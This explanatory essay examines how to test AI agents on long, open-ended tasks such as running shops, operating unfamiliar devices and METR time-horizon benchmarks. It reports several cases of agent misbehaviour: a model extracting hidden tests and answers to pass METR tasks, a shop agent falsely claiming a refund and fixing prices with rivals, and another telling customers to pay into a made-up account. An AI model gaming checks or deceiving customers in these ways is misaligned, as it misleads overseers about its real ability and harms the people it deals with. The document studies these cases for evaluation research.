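The longest public runs come from the AI Village, where language-model agents each have a computer, internet access and a shared group chat. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* traces the project to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed giving 100 agents their own computers and letting each pursue its own goal. The project began with four agents and grew to 27, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The organisers usually assign the goals but have sometimes let the agents choose. AI Digest describes four such weeks, each with 15 to 20 hours of running time, in *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, *Choose your own goal!* (2025), *Each agent* (2025) and *Pick your own goal* (2026).

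| Week | What the organisers asked for | Some of what the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Whatever the agents liked | Played the number game 2048, tried Sudoku, wrote an AI newsletter, listed supposed computer faults |
| October 2025 | Any goal except making documents or spreadsheets, or reporting supposed bugs | Made computer art, compiled a news digest, tried to build a program to fetch NASA's daily astronomy picture |
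| December 2025 | Something entirely new, with emptying the inbox as an optional extra | Built an activity dashboard, wrote to people about consciousness, listed more supposed faults |
| February 2026 | Something new, without sleeping, waiting or monitoring | Wrote dozens of essays on how agents work together, built an interactive history of the village |

The instructions influenced what the agents did in these weeks but did not fully control it. The organisers banned documents and bug reports in October because the agents were producing so many, yet one agent still wrote a document on AI ethics and governance. The organisers' review of 2025 describes OpenAI's agents abandoning assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. No company would have intended that habit, so an inclination can arise without anyone deliberately building it in.

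None of the four summaries mentions an agent watching a film. This is weak evidence about the agents' inclination to watch one, because a language model wrote the summaries and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes. It is even weaker evidence about their ability. In October, one agent took days to work out how to attach a picture to a social media post, so it might have had trouble playing a film if it had tried.

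The organisers call the village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Only one copy of each model takes part, with a single memory that carries over from goal to goal, so nobody can separate a model's general tendencies from the effects of its history. The agents also read each other's messages, so ten agents in one village are not ten independent tests of what agents do when left alone. In an earlier gaming contest, they copied each other's choices of game, but in repeat runs without the shared chat, they stuck with the first game they found.

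### Initiative and permission

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with instruction-following and weaken human oversight. In the AI Village, some people saw the agents' unrequested thank-you emails as spam, and the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. The unprompted test rewards a kind of initiative that such training and instructions discourage, so an agent that does nothing with a folder of films may be doing what its developers wanted.

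Peng and colleagues and Cloos and colleagues, who favour self-directed agents, have suggested safeguards. The former want separate systems to restrict the tasks that an agent sets itself, and the latter recommend safe, closed-off places for play. An examiner can reduce the conflict by telling the agent that it may use anything in the folder and may also do nothing. Watching a film would then break no rule, but paying for one with the owner's bank card still would. The permission is a mild prompt, but without it the examiner could not tell whether an agent that watched nothing had no interest in films or was waiting for permission.

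## Keeping a task going for days or weeks

An agent may start a task well and still lose track of it after a few hours. The agents on the simulated island did, which is why the researchers restarted them every hour. A single question cannot reveal this kind of failure. It may show that a system knows what a fuse does, but not whether it will remember on Thursday that it replaced the fuse on Monday, notice that it fitted the wrong one, learn how the owner likes things done, or change its plans when the owner moves house. People who want longer tests hope to see these abilities.

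An examiner has to decide whether the test should be long for the agent, or only for a person doing the same work. In the robot dog experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes to do work that had taken the team without Claude six hours, and a simulation can fit a year of trading into a much shorter run. An agent that finishes a week of human work in an hour may never have to remember anything overnight.

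### Jobs as tests

Most jobs continue for weeks or longer, so several people have proposed using them as tests. Nils Nilsson's employment test scores machines by the share of human jobs they can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute lists his 22 sample jobs, which range from dishwasher and roofer's helper to geographer and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those jobs.

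Nilsson's test covers endurance without a separate rule, because a receptionist who is excellent for an hour and then forgets who has arrived would not be acceptable. But a program that could handle nine-tenths of every job would score zero. Nilsson also wrote of "AI programs" in the plural, so 22 specialised programs could score as well as one general system. He did not say how long a trial period should last.

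The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, described two jobs in much more detail. In one, a care robot helps an old man keep living at home for ten or twenty years. Much of the difficulty comes from how long the robot stays. The man begins to forget nouns, and the robot has to learn how he talks around them. His grandchild grows from a baby into a college graduate and expects different treatment. As the man declines, the robot may have to take its main instructions from someone else. It also has to manage its own battery, repairs and software, and perhaps work out how to pay its support bills.

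Brooks's other agent has no body and plans services such as a hospital dialysis ward. Brooks stipulates that nobody has ever designed one, so the agent has no examples to copy. It has to consider bored relatives in the waiting room, and patients who miss a life-saving session because of bad traffic, without being told to. It then has to defend its plan to insurers and resist cuts to the parts that matter. A reader commented that people usually do a new thing badly and improve it later, so an agent that got the first ward right would be doing better than a human. An examiner could answer this objection by letting the agent revise the ward after some months of use, which would also test whether it learns from experience.

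Brooks did not set a pass mark for either job. He compared them to a doctorate, which nobody can earn with a single multiple-choice test, and thought that people would have to challenge and evaluate the agents over many years. Few AI models stay in use that long. If the developers keep replacing the care robot's software, a ten-year trial will test a series of different systems.

Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, from January 2026, takes only a few days, which is short enough to run. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, he gives the example of a machine that trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback throughout. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The judge doesn't reveal the job beforehand, because developers tend to tune their models to any test they can see. Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a machine must manage, and a few days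 in a call centre cover very little of the "most or all knowledge work" that he thinks the public expects of AGI. The test also leaves out physical work, which Nilsson and Brooks both included.

In a forum discussion of Ng's newsletter, *The Batch*, one participant doubted that a judge could design anything truly new. Even an invented call-centre program would use familiar screens and procedures that appear in a language model's training data, although a human recruit would know them too. The participant suggested that the test might really measure "integration fluency", meaning skill at combining known things in a new setting, which may be enough for an employer.

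Employers can also try models on work they already have. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is only one employer, but the result is a reason not to judge a model's fitness for a job from its benchmark scores.

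### How small errors add up

The calculation for the coffee-making robot extends to jobs of any length. If a job has n necessary steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before, its chance of finishing the job is

P(success) = p<sup>n</sup>.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
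| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete about nine in ten jobs of ten steps but fail most jobs of 100 steps. An examiner who watched only the first ten steps could easily overlook this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a similar pattern in practice in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It observed that agents often had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many together.

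An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it notices and repairs its mistakes. If it repairs a share r of them in time, the chance of a lasting mistake at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes therefore does as well as one that is 99.9 per cent reliable and repairs none. These repairs raise its chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent.

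The formula treats mistakes as separate events, but one mistake often causes others. If an agent writes in its notes that a delivery has arrived when it hasn't, every later order may be wrong. Other mistakes, such as burning out a circuit board, can't be undone. An examiner could test recovery directly by planting a false entry in the agent's records and seeing how long the agent takes to find it.

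### Task length in human working time

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the method, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with 50 per cent success. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

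According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from one towards zero, to each agent's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>),

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80 per cent.

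Comparing the two horizons provides a check on how agents fail. If an agent were equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, its chance of success would halve with each additional stretch of length h:

P(success) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>.

The 80 per cent horizon would then be h × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or about 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. The table compares this prediction with results on METR's original set of tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

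| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |

Both models fail short tasks more often than the constant rate predicts. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a model. Some half-hour tasks need a skill the model lacks, so it fails them however carefully it works, while some much longer ones suit it well. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two measured horizons imply a k of about 0.58. With that k, it would complete 28 per cent of tasks that take a person 24 hours, compared with 3 per cent under a constant failure rate. However, there was little data on such long tasks, and METR thought the upper limit of its estimate for the model, over 20 hours, was probably noise.

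The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty over part of the range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Both measured 80 per cent horizons are near the top of that range, where a slight change in a model's success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

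METR's tasks also lack much of what makes a job difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledged. A program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. A model could therefore have a time horizon of a week without having been tested on work with other people.

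### When an agent passes by cheating

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how the testers scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

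| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of reliable measurement |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried. Counting it as success gives the model credit for getting past the scoring program. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

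Someone who wants to hire an agent has the most reason to prefer the lowest figure, since a program that only appears to work is useless to them. A regulator worried about what a model could do might not want to rely on that figure. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

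### Longer tasks and messier ones

Besides dealing with cheating, METR needs tasks that the model cannot complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In its title, METR also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgement than at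 coding. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model by rewarding it automatically for code that works, but they have no equally quick way to check whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

Records from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI published about their staff's use of AI to estimate horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. He gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's results would give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

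Part of this gap arises because METR timed skilled programmers who were new to the work. An expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster, but even a tenfold correction would leave the extrapolations three or four times too high. The extrapolations may also be wrong for METR's own kind of task, because they are based on a general capability index rather than on METR measurements of the models in question.

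### Agents in charge of a shop

Running a business is a long task in which mistakes have lasting effects and the bank balance serves as a score. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, released a simulation called Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Each action is easy, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried finished with about $840.

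The agents were less reliable than the average suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its worst run with less than it started with, and every model had runs that went wrong. In one, an agent believed an order had arrived before it had, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI. Agents rarely recovered from such breakdowns. Andon Labs found no clear link between the breakdowns and the agent's context window filling up, so running out of memory does not explain them.

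Later models did better. In Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, although Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. The agent's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It falsely told a customer that it had sent a refund, and in a version with competing machines it fixed prices with its rivals. Money made this way raises the score as much as honest earnings do, so a business simulation has the same problem with cheating as METR's coding tasks.

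In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop. It managed the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while people moved the goods. It was good at finding suppliers but lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee asked why it gave staff discounts when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that the discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days, so a test limited to that conversation would have wrongly suggested that it had learned from the exchange.

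In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better records of stock and costs, and had to check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Most of the weekly losses disappeared, but the models and procedures changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The agents still needed supervision. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar shop in its newsroom, reporters who were trying to make the agent fail talked it into giving away its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars. A simulated customer who only buys snacks would never test the agent this way.

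## Why these tasks are hard to specify and score

Proposals for open-ended tests leave choices to whoever runs them, such as who interacts with the system and what that person wants. An agent running a shop faces a very different test from a reporter who wants it to fail than from a simulated customer who wants a snack. Similarly, two examiners could faithfully follow the instruction "Give the system an unfamiliar piece of hardware and see whether it can identify it, make it work and use it" and reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

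### The device test as a protocol

An examiner has to make at least eleven decisions to run the device test. The table gives a reasonable choice for each and another that fits the sentence equally well.

| Decision | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 59, drawn at random from a list of 2,000 low-voltage household and hobby devices | Ten that the examiner finds interesting |
| Preparation | A technician checks that each device works, then covers the labels | Leave the labels on |
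| Opening instruction | "There is a device on the table. Find out what it is and what it can do." | Name the kind of device |
| Instruments | Camera, multimeter, logic analyser, power supply with a current limit | Camera only |
| Internet | The agent may read any page, and the harness records which | No access |
| Human help | An assistant who has never seen the device and follows instructions literally | An engineer who may make suggestions |
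| Time and cost | Four hours and $200 of computing per device | No limit |
| What counts as working | A measurement that the examiner specifies for each device beforehand | The judge's impression |
| Judges | Two people who don't know whether a person or an AI made the attempt | The agent's own report |
| Trials | One attempt per device | The best of five attempts |
| Human comparison | Three hobbyists per device, with the same camera, assistant and limits | A professional who can handle the device |

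The choice of devices determines what the test measures. Devices from a shop's current catalogue would tend to have manuals online, while a recycling centre would supply obsolete and broken ones. The technician checks that each device works so that an agent does not lose marks for failing to start a dead radio. A device may also break during a trial, so the examiner needs spare copies for the other systems and the hobbyists.

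The opening instruction is hard to write because the goal can give away the answer. An agent told to report the humidity knows that it has been given a humidity sensor. But an agent without a goal can choose a trivial one, such as switching on a light on the circuit board. The examiner can avoid both problems by splitting the trial in two. The agent first submits its identification of the device, and only then receives a goal. The examiner marks each part separately to see whether the agent needed the goal to correct a wrong identification.

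Even the rule about internet access needs careful wording. If the agent could post as well as read, it might put a photograph on a repair forum and wait for an answer. People do this too, and it is a sensible way to get a radio working, but the test would then mostly measure the forum members' understanding.

Whether a model passes can depend on the time limit. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses whether AI can play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the post describes as close to a child's time. Both models pass if they only have to finish the game, but only Fable passes if speed counts. The post favors comparing computation instead, and by its rough estimate of what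 a child's brain uses, Fable learned the game more efficiently than a child would.

To define "working", the examiner has to turn each device's purpose into a measurable condition. For the BME280 humidity sensor, the condition might be ten readings in ten minutes, all within 5 percentage points of a hygrometer beside it, and a sharp rise in the reading when the assistant breathes on the chip. The tolerance has to cover errors in both instruments, say 3 points for the sensor and 2 for the hygrometer. For a sewing machine, the condition might be a seam that holds under a certain weight. Someone has to write a condition like this for each of the 59 devices, and decide whether an agent that gets the right reading but burns out the board has succeeded.

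The human comparison depends on whom the examiner recruits and what the examiner does with devices they can't work. If none of the three hobbyists can work a device, the examiner could remove it from the test, as ARC-AGI-3 did with games that too few people finished. The results would then apply only to devices that people can work out.

At up to four hours per device, testing one system takes up to 236 hours of an assistant's time and another 708 hours of the hobbyists' time, or almost 24 working weeks in total. Software usually comes with tests that an agent can run after every change at little cost. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) points out that programs that act in the physical world come with no such tests, so someone has to build the judge and pay for every trial.

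### From "any device" to a sample

People who propose the device test usually have in mind a system that could cope with any device. No number of successful trials can prove that a system meets that standard, though a single failure would show that it doesn't. Testing a sample of devices can only support a claim about how often the system succeeds with devices from the particular list that was sampled.

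If the system's true success rate is p, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is p<sup>n</sup>. After n successes without a failure, the examiner can rule out every value of p for which that run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The lowest remaining value is

L = 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

For ten successes out of ten, L is the 74 per cent mentioned earlier, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is one-sided because the examiner only wants to know how low the success rate could be. To raise L to 95 per cent at the same confidence, the system has to succeed 59 times in a row.

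| Success rate to support | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A system that can operate 99 per cent of devices would still fail a 59-trial test about 45 per cent of the time if no failures were allowed. Allowing one failure in 93 trials is fairer, but the examiner has to choose the rule before starting. Otherwise the examiner may be tempted to stop after a lucky run or add trials after an unlucky one.

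The sample supports only weaker claims about any small group of devices within it. If the 59 devices include only six with motors, six successes support a claim that the success rate for motorised devices is at least 61 per cent, although those may be the devices that most interest the examiner. The sample supports no claim about devices that were never on the list, such as hospital ventilators.

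### The unprompted film test as a protocol

The unprompted film test needs no power supply or assistant, but it is harder to specify. Besides writing the text that the agent receives and filling the folder, the examiner has to define "watching" and "reporting", which a direct request would make obvious. "Watching" could mean opening the file, or requesting frames from at least nine-tenths of its running time. An agent that reads only the subtitles may not have watched the film. "Reporting" could mean sending someone a message, or leaving a note that only the agent will read.

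One protocol would give the agent eight hours, three newly released films and a dozen other things to do, and let it use any or none of them. An account of a film would count if the agent put it where a person would find it. Two people who had seen the film would grade the account for accuracy, and the examiner would later ask fresh copies of the agent for accounts of the same films.

The examiner may need many runs. If the agent watches a film in 10 per cent of runs and reports on half of those, 400 runs will produce only about 20 reports. The human comparison is also doubtful, because people who agree to spend eight hours in a room full of films know that someone is studying them.

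Publishing this protocol could ruin it, because a developer who reads it can train a model to open video files and write about them whenever it is idle. That brings back the built-in-habit dilemma. But if the examiner keeps the instructions and the folder secret, nobody else can judge how strongly these steered the model toward films.

### The precision dilemma

All the tests have this problem to some degree. A precise specification narrows the original task and gives developers something they can train for. The protocol above, for example, reduces "a piece of hardware" to 2,000 low-voltage devices and "use it" to a measurement. A loose specification keeps the task's variety, but the verdict then depends on who judges it.

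The first half of the dilemma is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's bet applied the law to AI, noting that several profit-seeking corporations compete to beat the latest AI test, while none does this with tests of human intelligence.

Another reader tried to repair the bet's coding task, which requires over 10,000 lines of bug-free code. An operating system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and 10,000 lines of one programming language can express much more than 10,000 lines of another. The reader wanted to specify the difficulty but couldn't see how to do it "without being too specific about the task". If the bettors had named a particular compiler, developers could have prepared for it. It is also hard to judge whether code is bug-free. A reader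 of the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that even software in regular use can work for most purposes and fail surprisingly in specific cases.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus and Brundage, two well-informed people with opposite expectations, tried to agree on a specification for their bet. Brundage wins if AI can manage eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. They set the odds at ten to one, so if Brundage loses he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. Both also promised to donate their own share whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

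They left out tasks that involve physical action, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. Of the remaining ten, they thought ordinary adults could be expected to do four and experts two, while the last four push the limits of the most proficient people. Those four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

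Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI must complete at least two of the last four, and at least one of those must be a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning calibre. He therefore can't win without a judgement of artistic or scientific merit. The result also won't show whether AI passed the film test, since Brundage could win or lose either way.

The bet's other rules combine rough numbers with a lot of discretion:

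- **Tailoring.** Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some adaptation to each task is allowed at reasonable cost. The judges may decide how general the systems are.
- **Cost.** The tasks should be feasible for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort each.
- **Feasibility.** A task can count even if no system has attempted it by the deadline, for example because nobody saw a commercial use for it.
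- **Judges.** The two men choose the panel by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide.

The feasibility rule is fair to Brundage, since companies have little reason to spend a million dollars on writing obituaries. But the judges must estimate what a team could have built, which is harder to check than a system that exists. Ten person-weeks is also enough time to write a good deal of software for one task, so the judges will have to decide when adapting a system has become adding a separate module for the task.

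A reader pointed out that the rules don't deal with repeatability. One of the tasks is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. A system that manages this only 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one clean brief in ten attempts, so anyone who picks the best example can make it look reliable.

After publication, the bettors amended the wording. The obituaries now have to match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality. The bettors changed the mathematics task most. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, and Daniel Litt discussed his concerns about it with Ernest Davis, who had first framed the task. The test now consists of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the AI has to convert all 20. The papers may quote only theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that can be traced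 back to them with a limited amount of further reading. The bettors have not yet announced that limit.

The new version is much easier to judge, but it covers only a selected part of the mathematical literature. Twenty correct conversions out of twenty support a success rate of at least 86 per cent on papers of that kind. Requiring all 20 to be right is also strict, because a system that correctly converts 95 per cent of such papers would have only a 36 per cent chance of passing.

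Scores on the film task can depend heavily on the judge's opinion. One reader reported a discussion in which several people who had seen *The Sound of Music* more than five times still couldn't say how sympathetic to the Nazis Baroness Schraeder was meant to be. The same reader mentioned the disagreement over whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. One of the bettors replied that he would accept "hard to say", followed by considerations on each side. Another reader might fail even a careful answer of that kind, having argued that a system was certainly not an AGI if it missed the clue that the killer checks the soles of his shoes, presumably for blood, as he leaves her house.

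*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, reports that Marcus predicted no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. At the end of that period, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)". Marcus is one of the two authors, and he did not narrow the count beyond a range of zero to four, which suggests that the panel will have a difficult job. Nobody appears to have published a task-by-task assessment in 2026.

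### One task in several wordings

People also change a loosely worded task when they repeat it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) summarised the five tasks from Marcus's letter to Musk and reported that Matthew Barnett had added them to Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Next Web (2022) had reprinted the original wording, so the versions are easy to compare.

| Original wording, 2022 | Astral Codex Ten's summary | Change in the 2024 bet | Metaculus forecast in late 2024 that AI will do it before 2030 |
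|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on | Answer complicated questions about a film | New film, no reviews, no invented events, and more | 99% |
| Reliably answer questions about a novel's plot, characters and motives | Answer complicated questions, for example about its themes | New mainstream novel, no reviews | 99% |
| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Work as a cook in a kitchen | Left out | 27% |
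| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Much the same | Joining existing libraries together does not count | 88% |
| Convert arbitrary proofs into symbolic form | Much the same | 20 papers that meet certain conditions | 90% |

The blog's summary of the cooking task leaves out the words "competent" and "arbitrary", which account for most of the task's difficulty. For the novel task, the blogger had to guess that Marcus meant a new book that nobody had discussed, because language models could already talk about *Les Misérables*. The bet later made that condition explicit.

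Barnett's question titles stay close to Marcus's wording. *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* drew 296 forecasters, and *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* drew 402. Words such as "competent" and "reliably" must either be defined numerically or left to judgement, so a forecaster has to predict both what AI will do and how strictly somebody will apply those words. Part of the 99 per cent may reflect confidence that they will be applied leniently.

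On a separate Metaculus question, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance early in 2025. This is consistent with their confidence about films and novels, because the bet ends two years earlier and Brundage also needs something like an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

### Hidden tasks and fresh tasks

One reply to the dilemma is to write a precise test and keep it secret. The examiner could design devices with invented protocols, or withhold the list of 2,000 products until the trial. Developers could still train on similar devices, but that would at least teach the model something useful about them.

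Keeping a test hidden, however, prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes, so they have to trust the examiner. Using the test can also reveal it. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so when one of them is tested, every photograph the agent takes of the device goes to the company that will train the next model. After one trial, the examiner can no longer assume that the device is new to that company.

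An examiner can instead use a fresh task for every trial. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), for example, four models gathered evidence from the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches, then gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The answers could not have been in their training data because the matches had not happened yet. Each match's result then served as the correct answer, so nobody had to write one or argue about it.

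A newly released film is fresh but comes with no official account of the characters' motives, so someone has to write the questions and answers quickly. Fresh tasks also vary in difficulty. If a system scores 70 per cent on this month's films and its successor scores 75 per cent on next month's, the second set may have been easier to follow. The examiner has to give both systems the same films at the same time, and repeat the human comparison with every new set.

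### Panels and rubrics

Another response is to accept a loose specification and try to improve the judging. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, often uses a "resolution council", a group that would settle questions that precise rules can't. It adds that this helps only if the council is willing to put in the effort. The panel for the bet has a similar role.

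A panel's verdicts are more useful if the examiner measures how far its members agree before they discuss a case. Simple agreement can mislead. Two judges who each pass 80 per cent of attempts at random will agree 68 per cent of the time by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

If these judges agree on 80 per cent of attempts, κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That would be weak evidence that one system is slightly better than another. Judges can also agree for a bad reason, such as a shared preference for confident answers.

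An examiner can limit the judges' freedom by writing a rubric, a list of what a good attempt must contain, before seeing any attempts. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a rubric for a very small task, deciding whether a chess player has broken the rule that a player who touches a piece must move it. The system should miss fewer than 1 per cent of blatant violations. In cases people find ambiguous, it should give a reasonable justification over 90 per cent of the time.

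This scoring method handles ambiguity well because it marks the reasoning when no verdict is clearly right. A film rubric could do the same for the killer's shoes. But people still have to decide which violations are blatant and which justifications are reasonable, and Khoja leaves the overall verdict to evaluators or broad public consensus. The examiner also needs 299 blatant violations without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If one rule of chess requires that many cases, a rubric for any film or device would be enormous, and it would still omit good answers its writer hadn't thought of.

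### Fixed batteries of narrow tests

Some researchers would avoid the problem by giving up open-ended tasks. *AGITB* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes 13 requirements for a general intelligence, 12 of which a program can check. The system receives a series of snapshots, each a row of ones and zeros standing for signals such as pixels or sounds, and must predict the next one. In one test, a system that has learned a repeating pattern must predict better after a disruption than one that hasn't. In another, a system that has never received any input must predict a row of zeros.

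Šprogar also counts the possible patterns to show that a system cannot memorise them all. No signal may be on twice in a row, so a single channel has 11 repeating patterns of five steps. Ten channels together have 11<sup>10</sup>, or about 26 billion, and the number grows exponentially with pattern length and the number of channels.

These results don't depend on a judge's taste, and developers can know every rule without knowing the patterns. But the score is hard to connect with intelligence. A system could meet all 13 requirements and still be unable to tune a radio. The battery also excludes any model that has already learned from text, whatever that model can do, because the system has to start empty. Šprogar claims that humans pass all the tests but acknowledges that nobody can verify this directly, since it would involve comparing the internal states of brains.

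A battery can also use more familiar tasks. One definition of general AI on Metaculus requires a single system to pass a Turing test, score 90 per cent on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, and do well in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. The numbers are clear, but a developer who trained a model on much of the web would struggle to show that the training data contained fewer than ten SAT papers. Systems may also answer Winograd questions from statistical clues, so a battery can stop measuring understanding even though its pass mark stays the same.

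### When the judge is wrong

A judge may misapply even a clear standard. Li, Luo and colleagues report results from FailBench, a benchmark for programs that judge from images whether a robot succeeded at its task. The best of 13 such programs had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real successes that a program accepts and the share of real failures that it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5.

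If a judge accepts a share t of real successes and a share f of failures, a system with a true success rate s will appear to have the rate

m = t × s + f × (1 − s).

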